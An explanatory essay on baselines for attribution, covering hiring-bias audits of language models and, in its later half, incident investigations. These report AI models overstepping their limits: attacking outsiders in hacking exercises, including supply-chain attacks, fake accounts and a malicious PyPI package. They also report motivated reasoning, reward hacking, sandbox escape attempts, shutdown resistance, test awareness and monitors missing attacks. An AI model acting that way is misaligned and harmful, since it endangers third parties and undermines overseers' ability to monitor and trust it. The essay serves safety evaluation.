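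Accepted applicants are a natural baseline for a rejected applicant who wants to know what they had that she lacked. An auditor could count it as bias if she lost points for lacking something they had but did not need for the work. But the model's own decisions produced the accepted group. If the model has rejected everyone with a career break, no accepted applicant has one, so her break looks like an ordinary shortcoming, and her largest one. The auditor then judges her rejection by the standard of past decisions, whether or not those were fair.

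Changing only the protected attribute isolates the 4-point deduction for sex exactly, and any change in the score counts as bias. This is the cleanest test of whether the model responds to sex, but it also leaves the most potential bias uncounted. If the employer removed the deduction for sex and kept the one for career breaks, the model would pass, even if breaks had no bearing on the job. The deduction for breaks lowers women's scores by an average of 8 points more than men's, twice the deduction for sex.

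### When the explained part is itself unfair

Economists would put those 8 points in the explained part of the gap, because they come from a difference in measured characteristics. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination*, argue that such a difference can be discrimination too. One of their examples is the Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power*, in which the company required a high-school diploma for transfers between jobs. The rule applied to Black and white employees alike, but fewer Black employees had a diploma, partly because of discrimination in schools, and the diploma had no bearing on whether someone could do the work. The Court found discrimination that an audit comparing employees with the same education would have missed.

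Bohren and colleagues divide total discrimination, the difference in treatment between equally qualified members of two groups, into two parts. Direct discrimination occurs when a decision-maker treats members of the two groups differently even though they otherwise look the same. Systemic discrimination occurs when other decisions have already made equally qualified people look different.

In another of their examples, nurses rate patients' risk of cancer as low, medium or high, and doctors then decide whom to screen. The doctors screen white patients rated medium or high, but Black patients only if the rating is high. Suppose that among patients with the same medical history, nurses rate 30% of white patients high and 30% medium, compared with 20% and 25% of Black patients. Doctors then screen 60% of the white patients and 20% of the Black patients. If they applied the rule for white patients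 to everyone, they would screen 45% of the Black patients. The total difference is

60 − 20 = (60 − 45) + (45 − 20)

The first bracket is the systemic part, 15 points that come from the nurses' ratings, and the second is the direct part, 25 points that come from the doctors' rule. This is a Kitagawa or Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition applied to a different question, and it has the same index number problem. If doctors applied the rule for Black patients to everyone, they would screen 30% of the white patients, so the systemic part would be 10 points and the direct part 30.

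Bohren and colleagues measured both parts in an experiment with hiring managers. According to *Systemic Discrimination Iterated Audit* (Imas, 2023), 208 managers each rated how likely they were to hire the applicants on four fictitious résumés. Some résumés had distinctively white names. Others had distinctively Black names and work experience drawn from the same distribution as the white-named résumés. A third set had Black names and the experience that Black applicants would have after facing discrimination in earlier applications. The researchers took the rate of that discrimination from a field study.

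The ratings for this third set were about a fifth of a standard deviation lower than those for the white names. When experience came from the same distribution, the difference between white and Black names was small and not statistically significant. Most of the gap was therefore systemic, even though the managers knew how the difference in experience had come about. With 208 managers, the study could have missed a modest direct effect. In the paper's 2025 published version, Bohren and colleagues report two field experiments that support a similar conclusion. In one, employers discriminated more against inexperienced workers, who then lacked the experience that later employers valued.

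An audit that changes only the name would have cleared these managers. Whether they should be cleared depends on how we define "equally qualified", which Bohren and colleagues treat as the researcher's choice. If it means having the same application, only direct discrimination counts. If everyone counts as equally qualified, the entire gap between the groups is discrimination. If it means being equally productive in the job, a diploma requirement like Duke Power's counts as discrimination, but a preference for skills the job requires does not.

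Employers can reply that some characteristics are legitimate grounds for a decision even if past discrimination shaped them. A hospital needs surgeons who can operate, so it can't overlook a candidate's lack of training, even if a medical school's discrimination caused it. This reply is sound for characteristics that affect job performance, and choosing productivity as the qualification allows for it. But it justifies only the employer's decision. Unfair treatment by someone else may still have caused the gap, and an audit that labels the gap "explained" gives nobody a reason to look for the cause.

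### Sorting characteristics into legitimate and illegitimate

Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, try to build this distinction into an audit. They used American population statistics to generate 60,884 résumés for five occupations, so that education, experience, names and home states vary with race, sex and age roughly as they do in the population. Language models, some of which also read images, scored each résumé from 0 to 100. Yu and colleagues then split the effect of race or sex into a part that runs through education and experience, a part that runs through names and addresses, and a remaining direct effect. The split can depend on whether they switch qualifications or names and addresses first, so they average over both orders, as the Shapley value does.

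They examined 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and protected attribute. In 53 of them, qualifications and proxies (names and addresses) both had significant effects. In six, only qualifications had a significant effect, which an employer might be able to defend. In six others, only the proxies did. In another six, the direct and indirect effects were both significant but nearly cancelled, so an auditor who looked only at the overall gap would have missed both.

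They also found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 combinations where the résumé did not explicitly reveal race or sex, which they interpret as the model guessing the attribute from other details. A model that receives only a résumé can respond only to what is in it, so this effect presumably comes from details that the statistical analysis omits or groups together, such as individual first names. Some of the effect may therefore belong with the proxies.

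Yu and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which path is fair is a normative question, and that their own classification is one of several options. For instance, they classify experience as part of the legitimate path, but in the experiment by Bohren and colleagues, most of the discrimination occurred through experience.

Regulators also have to take a position on this, and the CFPB changed its position in 2026. Under its old commentary on Regulation B, quoted by the law firm Steptoe, a lending practice that looked neutral could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group. Lenders could defend the practice by showing that it met a "legitimate business need" that they could not meet as well in a less harmful way. The new rule, in effect since July 21, removes this test because, according to the agency, the Act does not provide for it. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes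 to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the agency had already stopped using the test in supervision and enforcement, and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. In *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the agency's reading of the Act. If they do, a lender's equivalent of the career-break rule would no longer violate the Act just because of its unequal effects.

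### Changing the name on a résumé

Labor economists have long used matched comparisons to look for direct discrimination. They send employers fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name and count the replies. In one experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies, applicants with distinctively white names heard back 1.6 percentage points more often from the same employer than applicants with distinctively Black names.

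In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) repeated this design with 14 language models in place of the employers. They wrote four pairs of profiles for each of 6,006 real job postings, which makes 24,024 pairs per model. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview.

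GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, answered yes 2.12 points more often for white names. None of the 13 later models significantly favored white names, and nine significantly favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Similarly, GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while most later models favored women, by up to 5.80 points for Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex. Gao, Jiang and Yan describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but the older generation consists of a single model.

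Many differences in the models' answers cancel out in these net figures. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers to the two profiles in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total, although its net gap was only 3 points. Some of those differences may be responses to particular names rather than to race. Pairs with two different white names would show how often a model changes its answer simply because the name is different.

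### Why realistic prompts change the result

A matched comparison changes only the name, but the auditor still has to choose the rest of the prompt. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that this choice can decide the outcome. They gave models real résumés with changed names, along with one of four instructions not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the racial gap in interview rates was close to zero. They then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favored Black applicants by 6 to 9 percentage points, and the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. Wherever a bias appeared, it favored Black over white applicants and women over men.

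The gap also depended on other parts of the prompt. With Meta's description, it disappeared when the three commercial models had to reason step by step before answering. It came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's description were responsible, but the gap was about the same size without them. Part of the effect could be arithmetic, though that can't explain which group a model favors. Suppose a model's scores follow a normal distribution and it adds a fifth of a standard deviation to the scores of one group. If it invites 50% of the other group, it will invite 58% of the favored one, a gap of 8 points. If it invites 98% of the other group, the gap is less than 1 point. Any change in the prompt that makes the model more or less selective can therefore reveal or hide the same preference.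 In the test with the top 10%, Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone, which left hardly any room for a gap, and Karvonen and Marks used an older Claude model instead.

An auditor who uses only a simple prompt learns how the model treats names in that prompt. Prompts and résumés from the employer's actual process are a better choice, preferably in several versions. Reading the model's explanations is no substitute for these tests. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name signaled a different group, and found that its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

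They also reduced the bias by intervening inside the open models, which required another baseline. They compared the network's average activity on texts about Black and white people, and on texts about men and women, to find the directions in which the averages differ. They then set the activity along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups' averages. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. When they set the activity to zero instead, the method still worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral, but Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers, so zero was not a neutral value for every network, as with other ablations.

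### What else a name changes

A name also suggests a person's education, wealth and citizenship. If a model marks down a name because it suggests poverty, the effect will appear as a racial gap in a matched comparison. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), another name-swapping study, therefore treats its race and gender labels as shorthand for what the names signal.

Many audits change more than the name. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for a man and one for a woman in each of six racial or ethnic groups. The versions kept the same qualifications and past jobs but differed in name, title, pronouns, a line about affiliations and languages, and a few descriptive words. These words were chosen to reflect how people often describe men and women, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women.

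Five models estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. The estimate for the male version was higher on average in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.8%. To find out what caused the gap, Keita and colleagues took 300 of the résumés and also paired male names with the words for women, and female names with the words for men. The table shows how much each change raised the salary estimate in the ordinary recruiter role.

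| Model | Male name, title and pronouns | Male-coded descriptive words | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | 1.03% | 0.62% |
| DeepSeek | 1.47% | 1.03% | 2.50% |
| Llama | 1.33% | 2.34% | 3.67% |
| Mistral | 1.19% | 2.48% | 3.67% |

For GPT-4o-mini, the gap came from the descriptive words. Changing only the name would have revealed no significant bias in this model, while changing everything at once would have led an auditor to attribute an effect of the word "decisive" to the applicant's sex. In the senior expert role, the name, title and pronouns had a significant effect only for Llama, while the descriptive words mattered for all four models. These words may be more than a confounder. If recommendation letters describe women as warm and equally good men as decisive, a model that favors decisiveness passes on a bias that began elsewhere, which Bohren and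 colleagues would call systemic discrimination.

The racial comparisons in the same study are harder to interpret. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the applicant's group from the full profile, the models recognized the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time and the white versions only 8%. When they didn't recognize the group, they usually answered that they couldn't tell. A gap between the Black and white versions may therefore reflect a difference in how clear the applicant's race is.

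Other details can reveal race when the name does not. Karvonen and Marks removed identifying information from résumés and added membership in the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). Models favored the applicants from the historically Black colleges. Colleges also differ in prestige, but the gap shrank when the researchers neutralized the direction for race inside the models, which suggests that race caused at least part of it.

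Yu and colleagues object that inserting names by hand disrupts the realistic relationships between attributes. This is the same dispute as the one between interventional and conditional attributions. Résumés that match the population show what gap the model would produce among typical applicants, but separating the causes of that gap requires statistical assumptions.

The studies also disagree about who benefits. Karvonen and Marks found a preference for women in interview decisions, while Keita and colleagues found a preference for men in salary estimates, though they used different prompts and mostly different models. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), a review of such audits, adds that language models are sensitive to prompt format and the order of candidates. It cites an audit by Vohra and Ravikiran in which ties and order effects were as large as the demographic differences they wanted to measure.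 An audit should therefore also measure how much the answers vary when nothing relevant changes, and show candidates in both orders if the model compares them directly.

### Dividing unfairness among features

After finding a gap, an auditor needs to find the features that produce it. *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) applies the Shapley value to the measure of unfairness itself. The method works with any of three common measures, which compare how often the model selects members of each group, how often it makes errors about them, and how reliable its positive and negative predictions are for them. A model generally can't be fair by all three measures at once.

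Choosing a measure of bias is like deciding who counts as equally qualified. Comparing selection rates treats everyone as equally qualified, while comparing error rates treats people that way only if they had the same actual outcome, such as repaying a loan.

The method first divides the model's result between the groups. For selection rates, it starts with the ratio of the model's rate to that of a random classifier. If R is this ratio for everyone, R_m for men and R_w for women, the Shapley values are

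men: ½·(R + R_m − R_w)

women: ½·(R + R_w − R_m)

Suppose the model selects 40% of men, 20% of women and 30% of people overall, and the random classifier selects 50%. The ratios of the model's rates to the classifier's are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6, so men's share is 0.5 and women's is 0.1. The difference of 0.4 is the 20-point gap in selection rates divided by the baseline of 50%. If the random classifier selected 25%, the difference would be 0.8. The baseline's selection rate changes the size of the difference but not its direction, and the two shares are equal only if the model selects both groups at the same rate.

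The second step divides each group's share among the features. A feature's contribution to the unfairness is its contribution for men minus its contribution for women. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues compared the Shapley value with four related formulas on census income data. Under most of the five formulas, age and weekly working hours disadvantaged women, while marital status disadvantaged men.

Looking at the two groups separately can also help auditors choose a remedy. If income raises the acceptance rate of both men and women but helps men more, giving it less weight narrows the gap but lowers both groups' acceptance rates. If marital status raises men's acceptance rate and lowers women's, giving it less weight narrows the gap and helps women. The overall gap does not distinguish these cases, and it can be zero when large contributions from different features cancel.

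These attributions still can't settle whether working hours are a fair reason to treat men and women differently. The auditor has to decide that, preferably without leaving it to the company that sells the model. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites 2020 research that found vendors' claims about reducing bias in hiring often did not match any defensible definition of fairness. Whoever supplies the reference sample can influence an audit's result, so the auditor should fix the sample in advance.

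## Choosing a baseline when auditing for dangerous behavior

An investigator who wants to know why a model attacked a stranger has a handful of runs and no second group to compare them with, whereas an auditor who suspects a hiring model of bias can compare two groups of applicants across thousands of decisions.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI models can hack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the exercise, in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with access to the real internet as well. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst run, it attempted a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people install.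 It submitted the code to a public project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who had no part in the exercise, into accepting it. No harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

Dangerous behavior is rare. After its models had attacked outsiders in other tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other sources, and found four incidents of that severity, which involved seven runs. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case. An attribution divides up the difference between a model's behavior and a baseline, so an audit that never observes the dangerous behavior has no difference to attribute.

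### Ordinary use

UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. Its exercise therefore differed in several ways at once from the model's ordinary use, which is the obvious reference distribution.

Suppose a model attacks outsiders in 40% of runs when three conditions hold together: the task is a hacking exercise, the permitted targets are impossible to break into, and the internet is open. Otherwise it never attacks. If the baseline is ordinary use, where all three conditions are absent, each condition has a Shapley value of 13.3 percentage points. If the baseline is other hacking exercises, where the permitted targets can be broken into and there is no internet access, the hacking task has a value of zero and the other two conditions have values of 20 points each.

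A lab can use these figures to decide which conditions to avoid. AISI, for instance, no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests. But the same model handles both the ordinary prompts and the exercise, so the comparison attributes the behavior entirely to the situation. Whatever made the model willing to attack is present on both sides and is attributed zero effect. The comparison will produce the same finding, that the prompt was unusual, for any model that misbehaves only in unusual situations, whether or not a better model would have behaved well in them.

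### The same scenario with one element changed

Investigators can learn more by changing one thing at a point in the recorded run and restarting the model from there. This is like sending out matched résumés, except that the investigators compare the run with an altered copy of itself.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) did this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary and continues from there. In the worst run, Mythos 5's summary described the maintainer as a "persona", as if the maintainer were a character in the exercise. The obvious explanation for the attack is that the model mistook a real person for a simulated one.

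To test this, Järviniemi and colleagues made the wording neutral and prepared 16 further edits, such as stating that the account was older than the exercise, that its connection to the exercise was a coincidence of names, that the maintainer was not an authorized target, and that an attack would affect real people. They ran 25 replays at each even number of edits from 0 to 16, 225 in total, and varied which edits they included. Each replay could last up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access responded to the model's actions.

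The edits did not lower the attack rate. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays, though the true rate could be as low as 89%. The edits did change its answers to direct questions. With about four of them, it said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Relative to the neutral summary, the information about the maintainer therefore gets an attribution of about zero for the attack and a large one for what the model says about it.

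Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section with instructions not to attack the maintainer and to undo what the model had already done. Mythos 5 now attacked in 3 of 25 replays, so the section's attribution is −88 points. They had already stated in one of the 16 edits that the maintainer was not an authorized target, which suggests that the explicit instruction made the difference. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining attack rate is about 3% to 31%.

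These results count against the idea that Mythos 5 made an honest mistake that correct information would have fixed. They don't rule out that a false belief played some part, because the belief may have come back during the replay. Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn of the 25 replays with all 16 edits. The longer the attack went on, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated. Another model, which judged only the results of Mythos 5's actions, found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 replays and evidence for a link in one. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, because Mythos 5's conclusions shifted toward whatever would justify finishing the task.

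Anthropic found a similar pattern when it replayed its own incidents. In those tests, the instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In one case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Anthropic replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to this plan and added evidence that the internet was real. The model's reasoning then included the possibility that the target was real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but the model still acted outside its permitted environment about 45% of the time. Adding a line that stated the host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

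Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. The table shows how often the model acted against the company in replays.

| Change to the transcript | Any action | Actions beyond reading data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| Record showing that the company was years old | 67% | 17% |
| Notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
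| Note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4.7 had already recognized that the company was real, so more evidence of this changed little. But it had assumed that the exercise gave it permission, and it usually stopped when given evidence to the contrary. Although the two models did similar things, evidence that a target is off limits would be a more promising remedy for Opus 4.7 than evidence that a target is real was for Mythos 5.

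A replay can also make a model look less dangerous. In 2025, researchers reported that some models had disabled a script that would have shut them down before they finished their tasks, which looked like self-preservation. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind added an instruction that allowing the shutdown took priority over the tasks. The models they tested then stopped resisting, which suggests that the original instructions had given them two conflicting goals with no order of priority.

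### How the edit itself affects the result

Investigators can also edit a model's reasoning. In another Anthropic incident, an internal research model broke into several outside systems, then recognized the name of a real company and stopped. When Anthropic replayed this moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original stop was partly luck.

Anthropic then wrote the beginning of the model's reasoning for it. The model stopped in every replay when Anthropic wrote that the environment was real, in none when it wrote that the environment was simulated, and in 14% when it wrote a neutral text. Stating that the environment was real raised the stopping rate by 94.5 points compared with the unedited transcript, but by 86 points compared with the neutral text. The neutral text is the better baseline because inserting any text may affect the model's behavior, and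 this comparison accounts for that effect. The shuffled changes in the MambaVision experiments served the same purpose.

A different change to the same run points to a different cause. The research model had begun to explore the internet after its assigned target shut down. Anthropic replayed the run, telling the model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In replays that started when the model discovered the shutdown, it always ended the task within four turns. In replays that started later, when it was already debating whether the internet was real, it ended the task within ten turns only 40% of the time. If the baseline is a run that offers this option, the cause of the attack is that the model had no such option in the original run.

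An edit's attribution also depends on its position. Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 55%, 45% and 40% when one, two or three of its own turns followed the reminder. It never did so without the reminder. The same sentence can therefore get an attribution of 90 percentage points or 40, depending on where it appears.

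Anthropic suspects that the model builds momentum, which would also affect AISI's replays. The replays began after Mythos 5 had posted a request designed to trick the maintainer into running malicious code, and the summary listed the next steps of the attack. Edited and unedited replays share this history, so comparing them can't show how much it contributed to the model's behavior, just as activation patching misses whatever two prompts have in common. To find out how often a model starts an attack, investigators need runs that begin before one.

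### Another version of the model

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking exercises in which no attack had yet occurred. Each exercise began with a summary of failed attempts to solve it. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason stated in its reasoning when it did not carry out an attack.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not attacking |
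|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

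The scenarios are the same for every model, so with this baseline we attribute the difference to the model. Mythos 5's extra 52 points over the earlier Opus 4.8 come from whatever changed between them. That may be skill more than willingness, because Opus 4.8 usually gave up when it ran into practical obstacles, and it reached its transcript length limit in 153 of its 200 runs. For the same reason, GPT-5.5's zero is not clear evidence of restraint.

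Mythos 5.1 is more capable than Mythos 5 but attacked in only one run out of 300, so skill can't easily explain the difference between them. Later training may have made Mythos 5.1 safer, or the model may have become better at recognizing a test. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that the attack rate rose from one version of OpenAI's models to the next in tests before GPT-6 Astra's public release.

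Anthropic's simulation gives much higher rates than AISI's test for some of the same models. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These figures include actions such as faking an identity, and the model that ran the simulation was trying to provoke bad behavior. Mythos 5.1 looks almost harmless in AISI's test but not in Anthropic's. The gap between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 is more stable, at about 60 points in AISI's test and 49 in Anthropic's.

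The ranking of models can still change with the scenario. When Anthropic gave nine models the transcripts of its incidents and recorded what each did next, Opus 5 never went along with the harmful plan in Mythos 5's transcript but almost always did in the research model's transcript. An auditor who had only one of these transcripts would reach the wrong conclusion about Opus 5. Each model was also continuing a run that another model began, so the results may not show what it would have done if it had started the run itself.

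A developer can train a version of a model that differs from the original in only one way, whereas two released versions differ in many. Anthropic trained a variant of Opus 4.8 to be more willing to exploit flaws in how its tasks are graded, which researchers call reward hacking. In a simplified simulation of an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, the variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs. The ordinary Opus 4.8 and seven other production models never did. With the ordinary version as the baseline, the extra training is the cause of the variant's attacks. Such training can therefore produce an attack, but the result doesn't show that it explains Mythos 5's behavior, for which Anthropic found no single root cause.

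Different stages of one training run can also serve as baselines. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of a run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one behavior and its users or developers favored another, then observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more often. The conflicting beliefs make each version's choice clear, and comparing stages shows how training changed that choice.

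Training can also make behavior safer. Anthropic measured how much models distort evidence to justify continuing a task, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 1 is best. During reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, Opus 5's average score fell from about 4.4 early on to about 1.7 late in the process. Each average covers 60 simulated runs.

### Dividing a rise in harm between the model and its prompts

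After a release, harm can rise because the new version behaves worse or because people use it for riskier tasks. Economists face the same problem when they explain a pay gap between two groups that differ both in their characteristics and in how those characteristics determine pay.

Suppose the old version of a model does something harmful on 1% of ordinary prompts and 10% of high-pressure prompts, such as tasks with a tight deadline and no permitted solution. For the new version, the rates are 2% and 40%. Meanwhile, high-pressure prompts rise from 10% to 40% of all prompts. The table shows the overall rate of harm for each combination of model version and prompt mix.

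| | Old prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 1.9% | 4.6% |
| New version | 5.8% | 17.2% |

The rate rose by 15.3 points, from 1.9% to 17.2%. The change in prompts accounts for 2.7 of these points at the old version's rates, or 11.4 at the new version's. The change in version accounts for the rest, which is 12.6 points on the new prompts or 3.9 on the old ones.

| Question | Comparison | Points |
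|---|---|---|
| How much would harm have risen if the old version had stayed in use? | Old version, old and new prompts | 2.7 |
| How much would the new version have raised harm if use had not changed? | Old prompts, old and new version | 3.9 |
| How much harm would going back to the old version prevent now? | New prompts, old and new version | 12.6 |
| How much harm would cutting high-pressure prompts back to 10% prevent now? | New version, old and new prompts | 11.4 |

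A developer who tested the new version on the old prompts before release would have expected an increase of 3.9 points, less than a third of what the new version adds with today's prompts. The most worrying change is that the new version is four times as likely to cause harm under pressure, and neither the pre-release figure nor the overall rate shows this.

The last two rows add up to 24 points, more than the whole increase, because each remedy removes the harm that arises only when the new version receives the new prompts. After a developer returns to the old version, cutting high-pressure prompts prevents only another 2.7 points. Averaging over the two orders, as Koh does for two groups, assigns 7.05 points to the prompts and 8.25 to the version. These averages don't predict the effect of either remedy, though they might be a reasonable way to share the blame between two departments. Reporting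 both references, as Quintero and colleagues recommend, gives the developer all four figures.

A developer who still has the old version can run it on the new prompts and count the harmful actions, whereas economists have to estimate what women would earn under the men's pay rule. Running the old version also avoids errors from sorting prompts into two broad categories. If today's high-pressure prompts are more extreme than last year's, a split based on those categories will wrongly attribute some of their effect to the new version.

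Even an accurate split doesn't show why the prompts changed. People may give the new version longer and harder tasks because it is more capable, in which case the harm attributed to the prompts is partly a result of the release. The explained part of a pay gap has the same weakness when discrimination has affected workers' experience.

Related methods explain changes in a model's accuracy. Koh cites Zhang and colleagues (2023), who compared a model's performance in two settings and used Shapley values to divide the difference among changes in how the data are generated. Singh and colleagues (2024) divided such a difference first among broad kinds of change in the data and then among individual features.

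Developers could apply this kind of analysis to monitors that scan transcripts for dangerous behavior. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of attacks in which the model's reasoning describes the target frankly, but only 20% of those in which it describes the target as simulated. If the second kind grows from 10% to 50% of all attacks, the overall catch rate falls from 83% to 55%, even though the monitor hasn't changed.

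Something like this could happen in practice. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could not. But hiding the reasoning doesn't always help, because the same monitor would probably have missed the research model's attack if that model's reasoning had not mentioned the harm.

### A standard of acceptable conduct

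A comparison between models can't reveal a fault they share. In Anthropic's tests of whether models would try to leave a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, Mythos 5 tried in 59% of runs and the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70%. With Sonnet 4.6 as the baseline, Mythos 5 looks 11 points better. If the standard is that a model should never try to leave without permission, Mythos 5 is 59 points too high. An audit for sex bias would have the same problem if it compared a woman only with other women.

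When there is no comparison group, the auditor can use a specified standard and compare what the model did with what it should have done. The cause is then the point at which the model departed from the standard. In the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 should have stopped when the only route it could find led outside the exercise. Investigators can replay the run from that point to find out what would have stopped the model.

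Whether a model passes an audit depends on which stages of an attack the standard forbids. Järviniemi and colleagues divide an attack into five stages, beginning with research on an outsider. They count creating a fake identity and every later stage as having effects outside the exercise. All the models frequently researched outsiders, and all except Opus 5.5 sometimes developed and tested an attack. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver one, so it passes a standard that forbids only delivery, even though it fails one that forbids preparation.

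Auditors also have to decide what a model should do when its instructions don't cover a situation. In Anthropic's four incidents, no prompt specified which systems were in scope. The attacks would be largely acceptable under a standard that requires only obedience to written limits on targets, but all four would violate one that requires permission before attacking anyone. AISI's exercise did list some systems as off limits, but the list didn't include the maintainer. In a few answers, Mythos 5 took this omission as evidence that the maintainer was part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues reject the argument because nobody would think to list an unrelated stranger. Requiring permission is the better standard for an agent with internet access, since no list could name everyone it must leave alone.

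The baseline also affects who seems responsible. In July 2026 Anthropic described three of its incidents as closer to operational failures, because a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. By September it considered the models' behavior misaligned. New evidence from replays was one reason for the change, but the two diagnoses also use different baselines. The first compares the incidents with a properly isolated test, so the cause is the misconfiguration, and Anthropic still believes that isolation would have prevented them. If the baseline is instead a model that respects other people's systems even when it can reach them, the cause is the model's conduct. Engineers who build the tests need the first diagnosis, while those who train the model need the second.

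### When a model recognizes the test

Safe replays are simulations, and models sometimes detect this, which can bias the results in either direction. A model that treats the people it attacks as simulated may behave worse than it would in real use, while a model that treats the situation as a test of its conduct may behave better.

Both problems appeared in AISI's 100 scenarios. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and the other models in less than 10%. Because GPT-6 Astra wrote this so often, its attack rate of 32% is hard to interpret, and Järviniemi and colleagues left the model out of their main analysis of the incident for this reason.

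Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned that its conduct might be under test in only 2% of runs. Later Anthropic models mentioned this much more often, and they also attacked much less. Suppose two versions both attack in half of the runs that they take for an ordinary exercise, and never when they suspect a test. If the first version suspects a test in 2% of runs and the second in 90%, their attack rates will be 49% and 5%. The second version would look much better behaved, although both attack equally often when they don't suspect a test. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the fall in attacks from Mythos 5 to later models reflects better conduct.

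Comparing edited and unedited replays of one model is less vulnerable because the surroundings are equally artificial in both. But an edit can change how realistic the replay looks. For example, a summary with unnecessary assurances that an account is real might make a model more suspicious. Mythos 5 considered in only 9% of AISI's replays whether the responses to its actions were simulated, so this probably had little effect on the main result.

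Discarding every run in which a model calls its surroundings fake would have removed all the runs with severely harmful actions from Anthropic's simulation. Mythos 5 treated everything as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but described the people as bots or actors. It was right about the simulation, but it had said similar things in the real incidents. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite OpenAI's report that models showed signs of thinking they were in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, even though that traffic was real use. They recommend that evaluators count harmful behavior as important evidence even when the model says that nothing around it is real.
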